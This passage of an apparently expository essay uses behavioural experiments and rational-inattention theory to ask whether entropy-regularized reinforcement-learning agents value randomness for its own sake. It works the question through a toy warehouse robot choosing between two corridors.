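Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, separated the motives for mixing by changing the options. In the first part, 900 online participants could choose any mixture of two lotteries. In the second, they could mix one of the original lotteries with the mixture they had made. A person who likes her mixture best should put all the weight on it. If her mixture only reflects noisy choices, she should again put more than half the weight on whichever lottery she favoured before.

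About half of the mixtures in the first part gave some weight to both lotteries. Among these, fewer than 15% of the observations fitted a preference for the mixture, while 75–80% fitted noisy choice. The noisy-choice category is much wider, and someone choosing weights at random would fall into it about half the time, but Adeney found significantly more observations in it than chance would produce.

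The entropy-regularized robot would count as a noisy chooser. Its first mixture goes left with probability 0.731 and has an expected reward of 1.731. Offer it a choice between the left corridor and a machine that carries out this mixture on its behalf. At α = 1 it picks the left corridor with probability

exp(2)/( exp(2) + exp(1.731) ) = 0.567

The agent gets no bonus for the machine's randomness because it happens outside the policy. An agent that wanted that mixture of deliveries, whether as a hedge or for its own sake, would use the machine every time.

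Adeney concludes that people who mix options would likely be better off always choosing the one they choose most often. Researchers treat trained policies similarly when they evaluate only the most likely action.

### Randomness as a by-product

A third possibility is that nobody wants the randomness, either as a means or as an end. Fudenberg and colleagues mention a reading of their formula in which acting carefully takes effort. A person who makes no effort acts haphazardly, and people accept some errors because avoiding them all would take too much effort. The divergence penalty fits this reading if we treat a coin toss as effortless. For the robot at α = 1, going left with probability 0.731 then takes an effort of 0.111, and the remaining errors are not worth the effort of avoiding.

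*Rational inattention* gives a similar account of information. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay study a person who can investigate the options before choosing but gives up some payoff to do so. They show that the best strategy produces choice probabilities of a softmax form that depend on the true payoffs and the person's prior beliefs.

Suppose the robot knows that one corridor is worth 2 and the other 1, but not which is which. It considers both possibilities equally likely and can check before it sets off. Each nat of information it gains reduces its reward by 1. A full check would reveal the better corridor but require 0.693 nats, leaving 2 − 0.693 = 1.307. With no check, the robot gets 1.5 on average. The best plan is a partial check that leads to the better corridor with probability 0.731. This check gains 0.111 nats, so the robot's net reward is 1.731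 − 0.111 = 1.620 on average.

These are the same softmax probability and guarantee as in the divergence version of the reward game, but here there is no adversary and no bonus for variety. The robot goes to the wrong corridor 26.9% of the time only because the benefit of better information is smaller than the penalty for getting it. If checking carried no penalty, the robot would stop choosing randomly.

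Two robots that both go left 73.1% of the time can behave quite differently under the changes described earlier. If the rationally inattentive robot already knows that the left corridor is worth 2, it has nothing to check and always goes left. Adding a second button for the right corridor doesn't change its behavior, because rational inattention treats duplicate options as one.

### The designer, the objective and the agent

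The question of whether variety is only a means can have different answers for the person who wrote the objective, the objective itself and the trained agent.

We can look for a designer's reasons for rewarding variety in what the designer writes and does. Lowering the temperature as the rewards become clearer suggests that the randomness was a precaution, and removing it after training suggests that it was there to aid learning. The warehouse manager who added a bonus for using both corridors had no aim beyond getting both used, and would presumably object if someone removed the randomness.

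In the objective as written, each nat of entropy is worth α units of reward, whatever the entropy brings about. In this formal sense entropy is not a means to reward, since the two terms are added and the agent can trade one for the other. That is why the robot keeps collecting the bonus when the rewards are certain, and why a second button is worth having. But the weight of a term doesn't show what anybody wants, since a designer can include the term purely because it makes training work better.

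A proof about a training objective can't show what the trained agent pursues, if it pursues anything, because that depends on the particular agent. The agent may be only a table that lists 0.731 for left and 0.269 for right. Someone who watched its deliveries could not tell whether the table came from an entropy bonus, a game against an adversary, a penalty for checking or a faulty steering motor. Longer tasks give an observer more evidence. An agent trained with soft values may head for a hall with many worthless exits, as if it liked having options, because its training rewarded future entropy. But if its policy no longer changes, it will keep choosing the hall even after the designer has no reason left for the bonus.

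If both derivations failed, it would be just as wrong to conclude that anyone values variety. They might fail because real reward errors look nothing like the adversary's permitted set and nothing justifies the uniform prior. Premise 1 would then lose its support, but the designer might still want the bonus for exploration or easier optimization, or might have copied the temperature from someone else's code without thinking about variety.
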